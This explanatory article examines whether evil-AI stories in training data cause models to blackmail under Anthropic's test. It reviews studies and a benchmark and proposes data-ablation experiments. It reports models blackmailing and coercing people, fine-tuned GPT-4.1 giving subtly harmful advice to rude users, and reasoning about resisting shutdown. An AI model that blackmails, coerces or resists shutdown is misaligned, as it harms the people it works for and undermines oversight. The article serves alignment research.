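When Anthropic announced the research, it said it believed the blackmail originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Many people thought Anthropic had proved this. Critics replied that good stories could reduce blackmail whatever had caused it, so a reduction would not show what the cause was.

The result is only weak evidence that evil-AI stories cause blackmail, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose good stories had a 90% chance of reducing blackmail if evil-AI stories were the cause, and an 80% chance if something else was. Observing the reduction would then multiply the odds that evil-AI stories were the cause by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely should raise their probability for evil-AI stories from 50% to about 53%.

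One rival explanation is that the model learned blackmail from stories about people. The scenario closely resembles such stories. In a well-made plot, an affair mentioned early will matter later, and a disgruntled employee who discovered it could play the same part as the AI.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) shows that stories about people can have this kind of effect. The study trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 very short stories in which one person asks another for help. In 100 of them, the helper starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The trained model gave rude users such advice in 16% of conversations, compared with 0.9% for a model trained only on the harmless stories. In one conversation, it gave sensible advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, but after an insult it recommended bypassing the breaker. It never gave harmful advice to polite users. In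 preliminary trials, stories about AIs did not have a significantly greater effect than stories about people.

A character's personality mattered more than whether it was human. When helpful and dismissive characters had different odd habits, the model picked up the helpful character's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive one's in about 10%. If this holds for ordinary fiction, Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films, may be fairly safe to depict, since it is nothing like an assistant. HAL, who is courteous and competent before he begins killing people, would be more worrying, as would a polite human adviser who turns on a client.

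A second rival explanation is that post-training gave the model a weak drive for power, perhaps by rewarding it for finishing tasks regardless of obstacles. Kutasov and colleagues counter that bad behaviour fell during further training with rewards. But they had chosen exercises meant to make the model harmless, so the fall is weak evidence of what rewards for coding or office work might do.

Hryszko (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?*, offers a third explanation. Developers reward a model both for pleasing users and for suspecting them of bad intentions, and Hryszko thinks this contradiction makes the model obliging in normal conditions and coercive under threat. The term "Hofstadter–Möbius loop" comes from Clarke's *2010*, the novel linked earlier to the refused shutdown. In the novel, HAL breaks down because it was given contradictory orders to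 be truthful and to keep a secret.

Hryszko changed how a prompt described the model's relationship with the people it worked with, but kept the model's goals and instructions the same. Coercive answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 41.5% to 19.0%. The other three models coerced people too rarely to show a clear difference. This result fits the contradiction theory, but it also fits Anthropic's, because a prompt about trust and cooperation begins a different kind of story.

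The critics are right about the cause, because nothing published so far shows that science fiction did more to produce the blackmail than human villains, factual warnings or the rewards in post-training. Evil-AI stories could still be the cause even if practice at giving advice reduces the blackmail more. The fall from 65% to 19% does show that a model's expectations about AI characters affect its behavior even after a round of ordinary chat training.

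### An experiment that could separate the causes

To find out, researchers could train otherwise identical models after removing one kind of text from each:

- stories about AIs that behave badly;
- factual writing about the dangers of AI;
- stories in which people blackmail or betray one another;
- the same amount of text about something unrelated, as a control.

All four models would then go through the same post-training and take the blackmail test. If science fiction causes the blackmail, the first model should blackmail much less often than the control, and the second and third should not. If the models are imitating human schemers instead, the third should blackmail least often. If all four blackmail equally often, post-training would be a more likely cause, and the researchers could check by testing the models before and after it.

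Nobody seems to have done this. Tice and colleagues removed fiction and fact together, and their models are too small to work through an inbox and decide what to do about it. *Story Imprinting* comes closest because it compares human characters with AI ones, but it trained a finished model on a concentrated set of artificial stories. When the researchers diluted the stories with ordinary text, as in pretraining, the effect was much weaker.

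The answer might also change as models improve. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports a warning from Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, that the problem could become far worse once models start to think of themselves as superhuman AIs. There is plenty of text about ordinary chatbots, most of it dull, but everything written about superhuman machines is fiction or speculation, and much of it ends in catastrophe.

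### Testing a model on the decisions of fictional machines

*SciFi-Benchmark* makes more constructive use of the same stories. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Princeton had Google's Gemini recall moments from 824 films, programmes, novels and science books in which a robot or AI made an important decision. Gemini turned these into 9,056 questions and generated alternative actions the machine could have taken. In one question, WALL-E, a robot that compacts rubbish on a deserted Earth, has to decide whether to keep a plant it finds in an old boot.

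Three people judged the possible answers to 51 of the questions. On the answers where all three agreed, the fictional machines' own decisions matched human judgement 21.2% of the time. Gemini matched it 79.4% of the time without written rules and 95.8% with the best sets of rules. One of those sets was a version of Asimov's Three Laws that Gemini had amended. Part of the improvement comes from an easier question, since the researchers asked whether an answer was desirable when there were no rules, but only whether it broke the rules when there were some.

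Gemini also wrote its own rules from the stories, and some repeated the stories' faults. A rule based on Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which robots wipe out humanity, forbade violence against people "unless in immediate self-defense". When asked to look for problems, Gemini found the loophole and banned any self-defence that might hurt a human. Long rule books were especially useful when the researchers told the model to swap good and bad. Its score was 23.3% without rules and 92.3% with a set of 128 much-amended rules about as long as a short novel.

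This is mild evidence against the simplest version of the self-fulfilling hypothesis. Gemini could recall hundreds of the stories, with some mistakes, and still rejected most of what the machines in them did. But the researchers asked it to judge actions, and a model can judge an action correctly and then take it anyway, as the UK AI Security Institute saw in its tests of cheating. Three judges and 51 questions are also very few, and the cases on which everyone agrees are likely to be the easy ones.

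### What writers and developers could do

If writers stopped describing dangerous AI, as some people have concluded they should, it would achieve almost nothing and would deprive people of warnings that may be correct. A novel of 100,000 words is roughly 130,000 tokens, or about one part in four million of the 500 billion that Tice and colleagues used for pretraining. The bad examples they added at that stage were equivalent to about 38,000 such novels, and even those did no harm that survived post-training unless they came late. The existing books and articles about rogue AI would also still exist.

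Avoiding descriptions of harmful AI behavior could even make good training text harder to write. The documents that worked best for Tice and colleagues often show an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it, so their writers have to describe that action. The model trained on filtered data, which contained few such situations, did much worse than the one trained on good examples.

Developers choose the text a model is trained on and the order in which it is used. According to Transformer, they could filter out stories and articles about rogue AI, label them as bad examples, or add a large number of good ones. The evidence favours adding good examples. This is cheap, works when done late in training, and lowered average scores on general ability tests by only two to four points in experiments by Tice and colleagues. Once good examples had been added, filtering as well made little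 consistent difference. The case for filtering is stronger for descriptions of how companies monitor their models. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argues that a badly behaved model would be more likely to make a mistake and get caught if it had to work out how to evade security itself.

Developers have to be careful about what they train on. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on examples very similar to the blackmail test lowered the model's score on that test without improving its behaviour in broader checks. A company that trained on such examples could easily believe it had solved the problem.

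Better stories also wouldn't remove every reason for an AI to misbehave. A science-fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article pointed out that machines in fiction often turn on people because doing so makes sense given their goals. A capable enough system could work out, without learning it from fiction, that it can't finish a job if someone switches it off.
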